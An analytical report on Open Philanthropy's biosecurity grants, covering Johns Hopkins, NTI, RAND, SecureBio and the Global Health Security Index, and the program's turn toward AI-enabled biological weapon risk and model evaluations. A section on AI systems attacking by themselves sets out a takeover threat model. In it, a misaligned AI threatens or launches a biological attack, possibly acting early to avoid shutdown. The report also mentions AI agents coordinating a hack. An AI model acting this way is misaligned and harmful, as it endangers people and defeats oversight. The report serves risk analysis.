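The 2017 general support grant came to about $5.3 million a year, but staff expected the center's annual budget to grow by only $2.7 million, from $5.3 million to about $8 million, because much of the rest would replace other income. About $1.5 million a year would let the center's researchers stop taking on projects they considered less important. Another $1.3 million would partly replace the unrestricted money that the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center had provided before the move to Johns Hopkins. The center would spend the remainder on new staff, including a communications director, and on the direct costs of projects.

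About half of the grant paid for the center to continue its research with fewer conditions. The grant also made the center dependent on a new funder, Open Philanthropy, which would now supply roughly two-thirds of its budget. Staff expected the center to become more independent and make more candid recommendations. This is plausible for its advice to the government, but the center now had less reason to disagree with its largest donor.

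The center gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did, and planned to devote only about a third of its money and staff time to them. The rest would go to general health security and preparedness. Open Philanthropy's staff thought this was reasonable because ordinary and extreme outbreaks would require the same systems for detecting outbreaks and distributing medicines. They also planned to keep advising the center on which projects to choose.

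Open Philanthropy renewed its support in September 2019 with a grant that was at first $19.5 million, according to Good Ventures' *CHS*. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* gives the final amount as about $20.2 million, a figure staff updated in July 2022. In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended another $10 million over three years. Average core support rose from about $5.3 million a year to $6.7 million, then fell by half to $3.3 million. The 2019 figure also includes the fellowship, so the drop in core support may have been somewhat smaller.

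The renewals suggest that staff were satisfied, but the public can't easily check their judgement. Open Philanthropy explained the $300,000 panel grant of 2015 at length, with a budget, a list of risks and questions for follow-up. Its published case for the $20 million grant of 2019 is two short paragraphs long. Karnofsky's review of the organisation's work in 2018, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, reported that the criminal justice and farm animal teams had produced internal reviews of their impact, but did not mention one for biosecurity.

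### Two pandemic exercises

The center is known for tabletop exercises, in which experienced officials play the leaders of a government and decide how to respond to an invented crisis. Open Philanthropy paid for one called Clade X, which was meant to educate senior US leaders, policy specialists and the general public (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2017). Many other exercises instead test one organisation's procedures.

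After the exercise in May 2018, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) published recommendations that included a stronger public health system, a national plan for using hospitals and other health care resources in a catastrophic pandemic, and an international strategy on research that increases pandemic risks. The center later repeated the exercise for a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to CSIS, the players included three members of Congress and two senior administration officials.

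Clade X therefore reached people with power over budgets and laws, but this does not show that any of them changed a budget or a law because of it. Such an effect would be hard to detect because the officials who took part were already interested in the subject.

In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worked with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation to run Event 201, an exercise simulating a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus. The center's *About the Event 201 exercise* lists Open Philanthropy as the funder. The scenario was well chosen, since COVID-19 appeared within months. But governments had little time to act on the exercise's lessons, so their poor early response to the pandemic is weak evidence about whether such exercises work.

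### NTI

Former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded NTI in 2001, mainly to reduce nuclear danger. NTI appealed to the program because it knew how to work with foreign governments on sensitive security questions. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded NTI $6 million over three years to expand its biosecurity program. Yassif was particularly confident in Elizabeth Cameron, who had recently joined NTI to lead the work after directing global health security and biodefence on the White House National Security Council staff.

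This grant was planned in more detail than the one to Johns Hopkins. About $2.1 million would pay for staff and $2.65 million for the direct costs of projects, including work in China and the development of international norms for risky research. NTI could use only $750,000 for ideas that came up later. Open Philanthropy's staff did not expect NTI to focus on catastrophic risks as much as they did, but their main worry was that NTI would need to hire quickly to carry out its ambitious plans.

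The program's grants to NTI from 2017 to 2023 included:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | $476,859 | Planning for the Global Health Security Index |
| October 2017 | $6,000,000 | Biosecurity program, for three years |
| July 2018 | $3,556,773 | Global Health Security Index, for two years |
| November 2018 | $1,904,942 | Projects on catastrophic biological risks, for three years |
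| February 2020 | $8,000,000 | Biosecurity program, for three years |
| May 2020 | $500,000 | COVID-19 work |
| December 2021 | $1,250,000 | Work on catastrophic biological risks, for two years |
| 2023 | $7,831,500 | Gene synthesis safeguards, the rules against biological weapons, and field-building, for three years |

Open Philanthropy lists the February 2020 grant at $8 million, while Good Ventures lists it at $7,000,045. Another donor may have paid the difference. According to Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative*, the May 2020 emergency grant could support COVID Local, an online guide for local officials, or help for low-income countries. It was small compared with the long-term grants, which suggests that the program did not redirect its institutional funding to COVID-19.

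By 2023 the stated aims had become more specific. In its description of that year's grant, Open Philanthropy put safeguards for gene synthesis (making DNA to order) ahead of strengthening international rules against biological weapons.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Index was the most visible product of the early grants and the easiest to test. It scores countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks. NTI created it with the Johns Hopkins center and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company.

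The closest existing measure was the Joint External Evaluation, which the World Health Organization launched in 2016, but Open Philanthropy's staff thought countries could score well on it and still be unprepared for a pandemic. An independent index would be less open to political pressure and could draw attention to governments that spent too little. Staff understood that similar rankings, such as NTI's index of nuclear security, had influenced governments in this way.

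Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the new measure would be any better than the old one, or whether enough public data existed to support it, so it began with a planning grant. NTI and its partners used the grant to develop a framework and gather data from four countries. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy funded the full version, covering at least 194 countries. When NTI announced this larger grant, it acknowledged that the Gates Foundation had also supported the project.

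The first Index, published in October 2019, gave the average country about 40 points out of 100. The United States ranked first with 83.5, and Britain ranked second. Staff had hoped the Index would put pressure on governments, but at a White House briefing in February 2020, President Donald Trump held up the ranking as a sign that the country was ready. The United States went on to report over a million COVID-19 deaths, more than any other country, and Britain also suffered badly.

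The Index's creators replied that it measures a country's capacities and cannot predict whether its leaders will use them well. The 2019 Index had warned that no country was fully prepared. It had also given the United States very low scores for access to health care and public confidence in government, both of which mattered during the pandemic.

This is a fair defence of the underlying data but a weaker one of the ranking, because few readers look past the overall score and a country could come first despite those weaknesses. Open Philanthropy had made much the same complaint about the World Health Organization's evaluation.

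The statistical evidence is more favorable to the Index. In a 2023 article in *BMJ Global Health*, Jorge Ledesma, Jennifer Nuzzo and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality, after adjusting for differences in age and in the completeness of death records. Early comparisons had found that high-scoring countries tended to report more COVID-19 deaths, but those countries are mostly rich, with older populations and more complete records. Nuzzo had helped to lead the Index, so the study was not an independent test. If its finding is right, the Index distinguished well-prepared from poorly prepared countries in general, but was a bad guide to how the highest-scoring countries would do.

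### Yassif's move to NTI

Yassif investigated the $3.6 million Index grant of July 2018. In November, Open Philanthropy recommended another $1.9 million for NTI, and NTI announced that Yassif would join as a senior fellow. According to NTI, her job was to carry out new projects funded by the grant, including efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and to reduce biological threats from powerful states and other actors. She had worked with NTI before joining Open Philanthropy.

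The concern is that a program officer might favour a future employer, or that a grantee might offer a job to please its funder. Open Philanthropy took at least one precaution, since its published description of the grant lists Zabel as the investigator instead of Yassif. The description does not mention Yassif's new job, when she began discussing it with NTI, or whether she had any part in the decision. The same concern applies to the earlier grants if those discussions began before July.

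Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* partly explains this silence. Investigators must tell the people who approve a grant about any relevant relationship, but since August 2017 the organisation has generally not published these disclosures, in order to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees. It also argued that ruling out every grant with a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities.

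Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* states that after a disclosure, the legal team, in consultation with leadership, may have the investigator inform the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer, or withdraw from the case. The summary is undated, so these exact rules may not have applied in 2018. Assigning the grant to Zabel is consistent with them, though Zabel was a colleague on the same program.

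There is no evidence that the grant was improper. NTI had received support for its biosecurity work before, and Yassif had the expertise for the job. NTI later made her vice president for global biological policy and programs, a post she held until the end of 2025. Her departure from Open Philanthropy left its biosecurity program short of staff. Karnofsky wrote that the program had "largely been in transition" in 2018 while it waited for a new program officer. Snyder-Beattie took over in 2019 and investigated that year's large grant to Johns Hopkins.

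### Fellowships, degrees and scholarships

Yassif and her colleagues thought that a shortage of experts would limit how fast the field could grow. They first addressed this with a $2.7 million grant to the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative. Each year the program selects about 28 people who are early in their careers or hoping to enter the field, introduces them to its many branches and connects them with senior experts. The Defense Department had paid for the program's first five years but did not plan to renew its support, for reasons that Open Philanthropy believed had nothing to do with quality. The grant came to roughly $33,000 per fellow, including activities for former fellows.

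Staff hoped that fellows would soon bring new ideas to government agencies and eventually lead some of them. It is hard to say how often this has happened. The best-documented influence of former fellows is on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program, both of whose leaders have helped direct money to a fellowship they once held. Yassif was a fellow in 2012, and Snyder-Beattie is also a former fellow, according to Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. Open Philanthropy mentioned Yassif's connection when it described the 2016 grant, but not Snyder-Beattie's when it described the 2019 one.

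They may have been good judges of the fellowship's value because they had experienced it. But Yassif attended while the Defense Department was still funding it, so her career isn't evidence of what Open Philanthropy's money achieved.

The degree program was slower and more expensive. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $1.86 million to support four PhD students for four years each and four master's students for one year each. The total, which also covered faculty time and a junior administrator, comes to about $93,000 per student per year. Open Philanthropy later added $3.9 million for the doctoral program, including scholarships for students planning careers related to biosecurity.

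Some grants offered a quicker way into biosecurity. The center's 2018 fellowship at SynBioBeta, a synthetic biology conference, cost $127,600, according to Good Ventures' *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*. The center also runs the Health Security Scholars program, which pays early-career professionals to work on policy. Open Philanthropy renewed the program in 2024 with a small grant.

The program also funded individuals directly. In a talk to effective altruists, Zabel (2018) reported that it had chosen its first six early-career recipients, who would use the money for graduate study or internships. It was looking for people who already shared its concern about catastrophic risks, and it wanted to help them enter the field sooner. In December 2021 it recommended about $540,000 for individuals' work and study, according to Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Funding for Individuals*.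 Open Philanthropy lists a further $520,252 for early-career individuals.

Zabel was unsure whether a lack of money was what kept people out of the field, and worried that applicants might take a scholarship as strong advice to follow a particular path when the staff did not yet know which paths were best. Choosing people who agree with the funder can also leave a young field with fewer people inclined to question its assumptions, a risk Zabel did not discuss.

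The wider field's response to this attention was mixed. Zabel said that many specialists had become interested in catastrophic risks, and pointed to a special issue on the subject in *Health Security*, the Johns Hopkins center's journal, which drew many submissions. The issue is a sign that the idea was spreading, but it came from the program's largest grantee, and researchers tend to write about subjects for which money is available. Others in the field worried that spending on speculative dangers would take money away from people who were already suffering.

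### Smaller institutions and an exit

Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program did not keep funding every grantee. Georgetown University's Center for Global Health Science and Security received $1.2 million in February 2020, another year of support at its existing level, according to Longterm Wiki's *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security*. A month later it received $2.4 million more over two years, which Good Ventures' *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* calls an "exit grant". This gave the center time to look for other donors while its funding from the program continued at about the same rate. Neither grant description explains why the program was ending its support.

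Later grants went to institutions that work on several kinds of catastrophe. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank in Washington, received $6.53 million for biosecurity fellowships, policy work and general operations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the British government on extreme risks, received $5.1 million in general support. Smaller grants included $450,000 for the Pandemic Center at Brown University and $286,000 for a policy fellowship at the University of Maryland. These grants made the field less dependent on Johns Hopkins and NTI but did little to reduce its reliance on Open Philanthropy's funding.

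### The California ballot initiative

In 2021 Open Philanthropy tried to change policy more directly by putting about $11 million into a proposed California ballot initiative. The initiative would have placed an extra tax on personal incomes above $5 million for ten years to fund pandemic detection and prevention.

The tax could have raised hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The campaign also fit the staff's original view that a donor's best opportunity might be to influence how governments spent their much larger budgets. But the measure missed the 2022 election, and its sponsors withdrew it in 2024 before a vote. The campaign had cost more than the program's 2023 grant for three years of work at Johns Hopkins.

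## How AI entered the program's priorities after 2022

For about its first seven years, the biosecurity program left AI to another team. After 2022, some of its largest grantees began studying how AI might help people misuse biology. In 2025, the program's head cited AI as a reason to hurry, and in April 2026, staff set out the AI projects they wanted to fund.

### From separate causes to a shared one

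Coefficient Giving's write-up of the 2013 investigation does not discuss AI. Staff already worried that making dangerous pathogens would take less and less training, and AI later gave them a new reason to.

Open Philanthropy made AI a separate cause in 2015. According to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), staff estimated in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI by 2036, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy funded academic research, new institutions and training. At the time, the biosecurity staff, including Zabel, were worried about other technologies, such as gene editing.

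OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the titles of the program's grants show no sudden turn to AI. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists 24 biosecurity grants from about 2023 to March 2025, worth roughly $32 million in total, and none has AI in its title. The titles may not reflect all the AI work funded, because about $9 million was general support for SecureBio and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which both work on AI as well as biology and could spend the money on either.

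In August 2025, Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that he wanted to put the program's main defences in place within about two and a half years. When asked whether AI was the reason for this deadline, he said "Possibly". He had chosen it partly because he thought the work could be done that fast. He added that even a 10% chance of AI speeding up the creation of biological weapons would justify moving very fast. The defences were protective equipment, safer indoor air, early detection and medical countermeasures, which would be just as useful against an attacker who had not used AI.

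Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (April 2026) was more specific. It listed viruses engineered with AI tools, alongside mirror bacteria, as possible sources of some of the biggest risks to humanity. It invited proposals in four areas: stopping pathogens from spreading, safeguards and governance for risky technology, policy and advocacy, and bringing people into the field. AI mattered most in safeguards and governance. Staff wrote that grants there would sometimes concern a particular technology such as mirror life, but would more commonly aim to stop AI from helping malicious groups develop weapons.

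Within AI, staff mainly wanted safeguards that could detect or deter misuse and keep working as AI became better at writing code, and tests "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action". They called some of these tests "rule-in" evaluations, meaning that a positive result should establish a danger. If a test is too easy, a model that fails it is probably safe, but passing it doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. One test they suggested would measure whether AI can help experts, because recent studies had concentrated on novices.

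In September 2026, Coefficient Giving published a post about scaling up both its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking. From 2024 to 2025, its commitments to AI safety had risen from $168 million to $351 million, and its biosecurity grants from $30 million to $65 million. Both continued to grow quickly in 2026, although the two budgets remained separate.

### How AI could help a human attacker

When it announced the call for proposals, Coefficient Giving (2026) warned both of people misusing AI and of AI systems causing harm themselves. The argument about human misuse has six steps:

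1. Some people or groups would cause mass death if they had the means.
2. What stops them at present is mainly a lack of skill.
3. AI can supply much of the missing skill by answering questions, correcting mistakes and pointing out problems that a beginner would not know to ask about.
4. This help is good enough to get them through the physical work in a laboratory.
5. They can get round the safeguards on AI models and obtain the materials they need.
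6. The pathogen then spreads before anyone can contain it.

Snyder-Beattie defends the first two steps in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*. He attributes the rarity of bioterrorism to technical limits and argues that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. This is hard to check because the historical record looks the same whether groups had no interest in trying or never tried because the task looked hopeless.

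His estimates also explain why he cares so much about who benefits from AI. He attributes about 80% of the risk from human actors to non-state groups and 15% to states, so doubling the danger from non-state groups would raise the total far more than doubling the danger from states. State programs already employ experts, so chatbots that mainly help people with less training would mostly increase the risk from non-state groups. AI that mainly helps experts would also strengthen states and might make possible weapons that no one can make today.

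The fourth step is the most disputed. Wiblin suggested that work that once took thousands of people, in a program like the Soviet Union's, might eventually take only dozens. But he also said that laboratory biology is famously fiddly, and Snyder-Beattie agreed. A person may understand every instruction and still fail, because much of the skill comes from practice. If lack of practice is the main obstacle, better advice will add less to the danger than a model's exam results would suggest. Researchers have since tested this directly by comparing how people perform with and without AI.

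Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make the fifth step easier. A company can monitor customers who use a model on its own servers and block those who seem dangerous, but it loses this control once it releases the weights. So even excellent safeguards at the leading companies may only delay misuse until open models reach the same level. Coefficient Giving asked for research on how quickly open models are catching up in abilities relevant to biological weapons, and how much of their progress comes from distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another.

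Snyder-Beattie does not think open models make attacks inevitable. Even with frightening instructions, an attacker needs physical materials, and suppliers can check who is buying them. This supports synthesis screening, which could work whichever model gave the advice. He also recommends stronger safeguards on AI and more government intelligence work against would-be attackers. He thinks such measures are easier to achieve than, for instance, a system for verifying that states obey the ban on biological weapons.

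### How an AI system could attack by itself

The other possibility is that an AI system uses biotechnology to harm people on its own initiative. It might do so as part of an attempt to take power from humans, or threaten to do so in order to get its way. This argument needs different assumptions:

1. Developers build a system that can carry out long projects and that pursues aims they did not intend.
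2. The system would advance those aims by killing, weakening or threatening people.
3. Biology suits this purpose at least as well as other means, such as cyberattacks.
4. The system can get laboratory work done, through people or automated equipment.
5. It can survive the damage it causes, or it expects the threat alone to be enough.

The first assumption has become easier to believe. Coefficient Giving's September post mentioned an incident in which OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. The incident suggests that agents can work together on a harmful project. It is much weaker evidence that an AI system would try to kill people or could manage laboratory work.

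AI systems depend on people for chips and electricity, so a system that killed most of humanity too early might also destroy itself. Threatening an attack would avoid this problem, because the system would only have to convince people that it could carry one out. An attack that weakened governments without destroying industry might also serve the system's purpose.

A reader of Snyder-Beattie's essay argued that defences could matter even against an AI system clever enough to attempt a takeover. Such a system might seem likely to wait until it was sure to win, which would make defences useless, but it might act early, while its odds were still poor, if it expected its developers to switch it off or replace it within a year. Anything that made an attack less effective could then decide the outcome, and might even deter the system from trying.

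Snyder-Beattie's percentages cover terrorists, states and scientists, but he treats AI systems as a separate category that "might end up dominating all three". He has also written that AI takeover and AI threats are among the scenarios he finds hardest to rule out. He may therefore regard AI systems as the greatest danger, even though most of the AI projects his program asked for in 2026 addressed misuse by people.

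One reason for this apparent mismatch is that the AI safety budget covers the most direct remedy, which is making AI systems obey their developers. Another is that some biosecurity measures help in both cases.

| Measure | Against people who misuse AI | Against an AI system acting by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Show which models need safeguards | Show whether a system could attack, but not whether it would |
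| Blocking dangerous requests and users | Useful while the best models stay under company control | Little use if the system is not under its developer's control |
| Making AI obey its developers | Helps only if developers also train it to refuse dangerous requests | The most direct remedy |
| Synthesis screening | Makes materials harder to get | Also useful, unless the system can deceive suppliers |
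| Respirators and clean air | Protect people whoever the attacker is | Protect people whoever the attacker is |

A donor unsure which danger is greater therefore has a good reason to buy respirators. They are also the measure least affected by how fast AI improves, although they do not prevent attacks.

### RAND

The program's largest grant connected with its turn toward AI went to RAND, a California research institute that has long advised the US government. In May 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a gift for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he assigned it to biosecurity. Open Philanthropy described the gift as $14 million. It is also reported as about $17 million, perhaps because the amount later grew, as it did with the 2019 grant to Johns Hopkins.

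The gift was for policy and technical research on how best to improve biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and for training people to work in the field. AI does not appear in the description. Snyder-Beattie recommended the gift, which came from the biosecurity program.

The AI program was funding RAND separately. In April 2023 it gave $5.5 million for a technology policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Staff said they had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work on technology and security, some of it in the White House. In October the program gave another $10.5 million, which could also be used for a center for China studies and RAND's graduate school, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The AI governance team later gave $6 million to RAND's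 Technology and Security Policy Center, as Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records. These three gifts total $22 million, well above what the biosecurity program gave.

RAND has since published a good deal on AI and biological weapons, and its researchers have expressed differing views. One RAND paper found that the language models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Berger and Oehlsen contrast it with a paper by other researchers, which found that such models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. Politico discussed the disagreement in 2024. Open Philanthropy had funded the groups behind both papers, which Berger and Oehlsen present as a sign that it supports people who disagree.

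A year later, RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached a more worrying conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They called for tests based on the separate tasks an attacker would have to complete. They thought developers could also use these tests to make models safer before release, but warned that better tests might not be enough. Models had improved in the meantime, and the two papers used different methods, so their different conclusions do not mean the earlier finding was wrong.

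RAND also worked with the Johns Hopkins center, the program's oldest large grantee. In RAND's *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, three researchers from the center and two from RAND discussed safety tests that Los Alamos National Laboratory was running with OpenAI. They argued that much more was needed. In August 2026 RAND published nine strategies for reducing the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND regards the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable if government, scientists, health agencies and technology companies all act.

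It is hard to say which of these publications the 2023 gift paid for, because Matheny could divide it as he liked within biosecurity and RAND also had AI money from the same funder. The gift probably helped build the staff and expertise behind some of the publications. RAND published a reassuring result as well as alarming ones, so there is little sign that the funder dictated its findings, though the money may well have influenced which questions its researchers asked.

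*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico report from late 2023, describes growing scrutiny of RAND, including from its own staff, for taking more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for AI and biosecurity. The three gifts dated 2023 total about $30 million. Senior people at RAND had also given extensive advice on President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. A research institute can properly advise the government, but RAND was helping to write the rules on AI while one donor was paying for its work on the subject.

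### SecureBio and Kevin Esvelt's group

SecureBio came out of the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who leads the Sculpting Evolution research group at the MIT Media Lab. Open Philanthropy first supported Esvelt in March 2019, on Zabel's recommendation, with $1 million over two years for research on global catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare. By the second grant, described in Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Media Lab — Kevin Esvelt’s Research (2021)*, all of the work was related to biosecurity.

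Esvelt co-founded the nonprofit SecureBio in 2022. One of its two teams tests AI models and the other looks for new pathogens in wastewater, according to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio*. Esvelt also co-founded SecureDNA, a legally separate project that screens DNA orders. The program continued to support the MIT group after SecureBio began.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Esvelt's MIT group | $1,000,000 | Catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare |
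| March 2021 | Esvelt's MIT group | $1,000,000 | Biosecurity research |
| December 2022 | Esvelt's MIT group | $2,648,881 | Mainly early detection of threats |
| 2022 | SecureBio | $1,420,937 | Reducing risks from advanced biotechnology |
| About 2023 | SecureBio | $570,000 | Early warning of new pathogens |
| November 2024 | SecureBio | $4,000,000 | General support for three years |
| February 2025 | SecureBio | $3,430,000 | Nucleic Acid Observatory, its pathogen detection project |
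| March 2025 | Esvelt's MIT group | $264,000 | General support |

The program's four grants to SecureBio total about $9.4 million, and those to the MIT group total about $4.9 million. Open Philanthropy says it gave a further $451,571 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university researchers, for its work with Esvelt's group. Open Philanthropy first listed the early-warning grant at $340,000 and later increased it.

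Not all of SecureBio's money should be counted as AI funding. The two detection grants total $4 million, or 42% of the money. Another 15% is a grant for research on advanced biotechnology, whose description does not mention AI. The general support could have paid for AI work, but Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* mentions only new technologies and policy proposals against catastrophic pandemics.

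Still, the general support may have mattered a lot for AI, because SecureBio could use it to hire specialists before anyone commissioned a test from them. SecureBio was already studying AI models when Coefficient Giving asked for more such work in 2026. The program had thus helped build one of the field's main AI testers while making few grants specifically for AI.

### What the AI program paid for

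Much of the money that was explicitly for AI and biology came from sources other than Open Philanthropy. SecureBio's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* credits the AI Safety Fund with supporting the test's development. The Forum is an association of leading AI companies that works with the fund. When SecureBio evaluates a company's new model, the company typically pays.

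In March 2025, Open Philanthropy's AI program recommended $37,000 to extend the test by measuring how well a group of experts could answer its questions together, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. Earlier comparisons had used virologists working alone. A team is harder for an AI model to beat and closer to how laboratories solve problems. Open Philanthropy also recommended $18,550 for an online dashboard to track how leading models perform on biology tests.

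These sums are tiny compared with the RAND gifts, but the AI program's interest in biology went beyond the work they paid for. In their 2025 essay, Berger and Oehlsen put the misuse of AI to design biological weapons first among the dangers that concerned them. They listed tests of biological research ability among the work they valued and had partly funded, along with several kinds of safeguard, such as software that detects harmful outputs and methods that make a model's protections harder to remove.

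In practice, the AI program mostly dealt with AI models, and the biosecurity program with pathogens and the institutions that study them. The boundary was never strict. A $2.3 million grant to Global Shield, which campaigns on several global risks, appears among the biosecurity grants but belongs to the AI program's focus area. The biosecurity program moved further into AI work in 2026, when it invited proposals for misuse detectors, tests of AI models, and independent attempts to find weaknesses in companies' safeguards.

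The turn toward AI was less abrupt than it looks. Part of what changed in 2026 was which team requested the work, and the organisation had been funding AI-biology projects outside its biosecurity budget all along.

### Why the priorities changed

Much of the government money expected after COVID-19 never came, so the program probably didn't turn to AI because governments had taken over its older work and left AI as the main gap. In 2021 the White House proposed a pandemic preparedness plan costing about $65 billion, but Congress funded little of it. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues that private donors are needed partly because governments failed to act even after the pandemic. That failure is a reason to spend more on biosecurity in general, but not to give AI special priority.

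The collapse of FTX may seem a likelier explanation because of its timing. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, financed a foundation called the FTX Future Fund. The fund began work in February 2022 with AI and biological risk among its priorities, and planned to give at least $100 million that year. FTX went bankrupt in November, the same month that ChatGPT appeared, and Open Philanthropy lost its most important potential partner in work on AI and biological risk.

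FTX's collapse at first made Open Philanthropy more cautious. It paused most new commitments in its work on the long-term future while it reconsidered its standards, since more projects would now be competing for its money. The collapse may have made SecureBio and similar groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy. But it removed a donor to both AI and biology, so it does not explain a change in the balance between them. It also fits poorly with the program's later growth, because the program still spent only $30 million in 2024, two years after FTX failed.

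Progress in AI fits the dates better. In February 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said their models were approaching the point where they could help design biological weapons. Berger and Oehlsen cite these statements, along with rapid improvement in virology, as evidence that the danger was becoming real. The program's spending more than doubled that year. The kinds of AI project in the 2026 call also make sense as a response to better models, because testing whether AI could help experts would have had little point when it could barely help beginners.

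Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive have shortened, partly because of the same progress. In September 2026, the head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that many experts now expected it sooner, possibly within a few years. The head's own view had also changed, for reasons that included rapid improvement in AI's abilities, its growing use for programming and the revenue of AI companies. These forecasts affect more than AI projects. If dangerous AI may arrive soon, a respirator stockpile that takes ten years to build could come too late, so the program has to spend faster on respirators as well.

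But Coefficient Giving gave these reasons for the urgency of its AI work "in particular", and did not separately explain the growth in biosecurity. It also expected many new donors and wanted organisations to grow in time to use their money well, so it was expanding global health and farm animal welfare too. Some of the increase in biosecurity spending would therefore probably have happened without any new worry about AI. A change in management may also have contributed. The current head of both programs took over around March 2025 and has since shortened investigations and encouraged grantees to ask for more money.

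Staff judgement best explains what the program did with the extra money. Snyder-Beattie has run the program since 2019, so the change did not come from a new leader with different interests. He had long expected engineered pathogens to be the main threat, and AI strengthened the case for that view. He also had a reason for urgency that did not depend on AI. When Coefficient Giving announced the 2026 call, it warned that well-meaning scientists could cause a catastrophe by creating mirror bacteria, and it listed this danger separately from the two dangers from AI.

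## Testing whether AI helps people misuse biology

The most disputed step in the argument about human misuse is whether a model's advice can get a beginner through real laboratory work. Researchers have studied this in three ways. They use question sets to measure how well models answer questions about biology. They run red-team exercises, in which people play attackers and write plans, with or without a model. They also run controlled trials to compare how well people with and without AI carry out the work itself, on a computer or in a laboratory.

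By 2025 a leading model outscored most virologists on a set of difficult questions. Studies published in 2026 found that models greatly helped novices with biology problems on a computer, but did not significantly increase the number who completed a series of laboratory tasks. The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a large effect, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

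In 2026, Coefficient Giving requested "rule-in" tests, which are meant to show that an AI model is dangerous. Doctors similarly distinguish tests that rule a disease in from tests that rule it out. A rule-in test must be hard enough, and close enough to the real task, that a harmless model would almost certainly fail it. A harmless model might pass an easier test, so an easier test can only rule danger out, when a model fails it.

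A test can provide much stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 99% of dangerous models would pass a set of biology questions, but so would 80% of harmless ones. Someone who initially put the chance that a model was dangerous at 50% would lower it to about 5% if the model failed, but raise it only to about 55% if it passed.

Most question sets can only help rule out danger, when a model scores poorly, and leading models now do well on many of them. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models for scientific work, describes an evaluation of 27 leading models in which several matched or beat experts on two well-known sets of biology questions. Those two sets can no longer help rule out danger from the models that did this well, but the high scores don't show that those models are dangerous.

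### What question sets measure

SecureBio's 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on laboratory work with viruses, is much harder. Expert virologists who could use the internet got 22.1% right on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% right and outscored 94% of the experts.

Both scores look low partly because the test-taker has to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten to get a question right. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

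A model could beat most virologists on this test and still be of little use to an attacker. Its answers might only repeat what a search engine would find. Experts wrote the questions and included the relevant details, but a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Even a correct answer doesn't give anyone the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

Developers still rely on the test. One included it in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, but treated it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The developer counts 279 questions in the full test and left out the 172 that require images, so its results cover 107 and are not directly comparable with o3's 43.8%.

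### Planning an attack on paper

The studies from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved so much. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues asked three groups of MIT students, none with graduate training in science, to use chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate pathogens and described in general terms how a person might obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group, so it showed what chatbots would disclose but not whether the students could have found the same information with a search engine.

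*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, made the missing comparison between teams with and without a language model. Its 12 main teams, each of three researchers, played groups such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a model. Each team spent seven weeks writing a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight specialists in biology or security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

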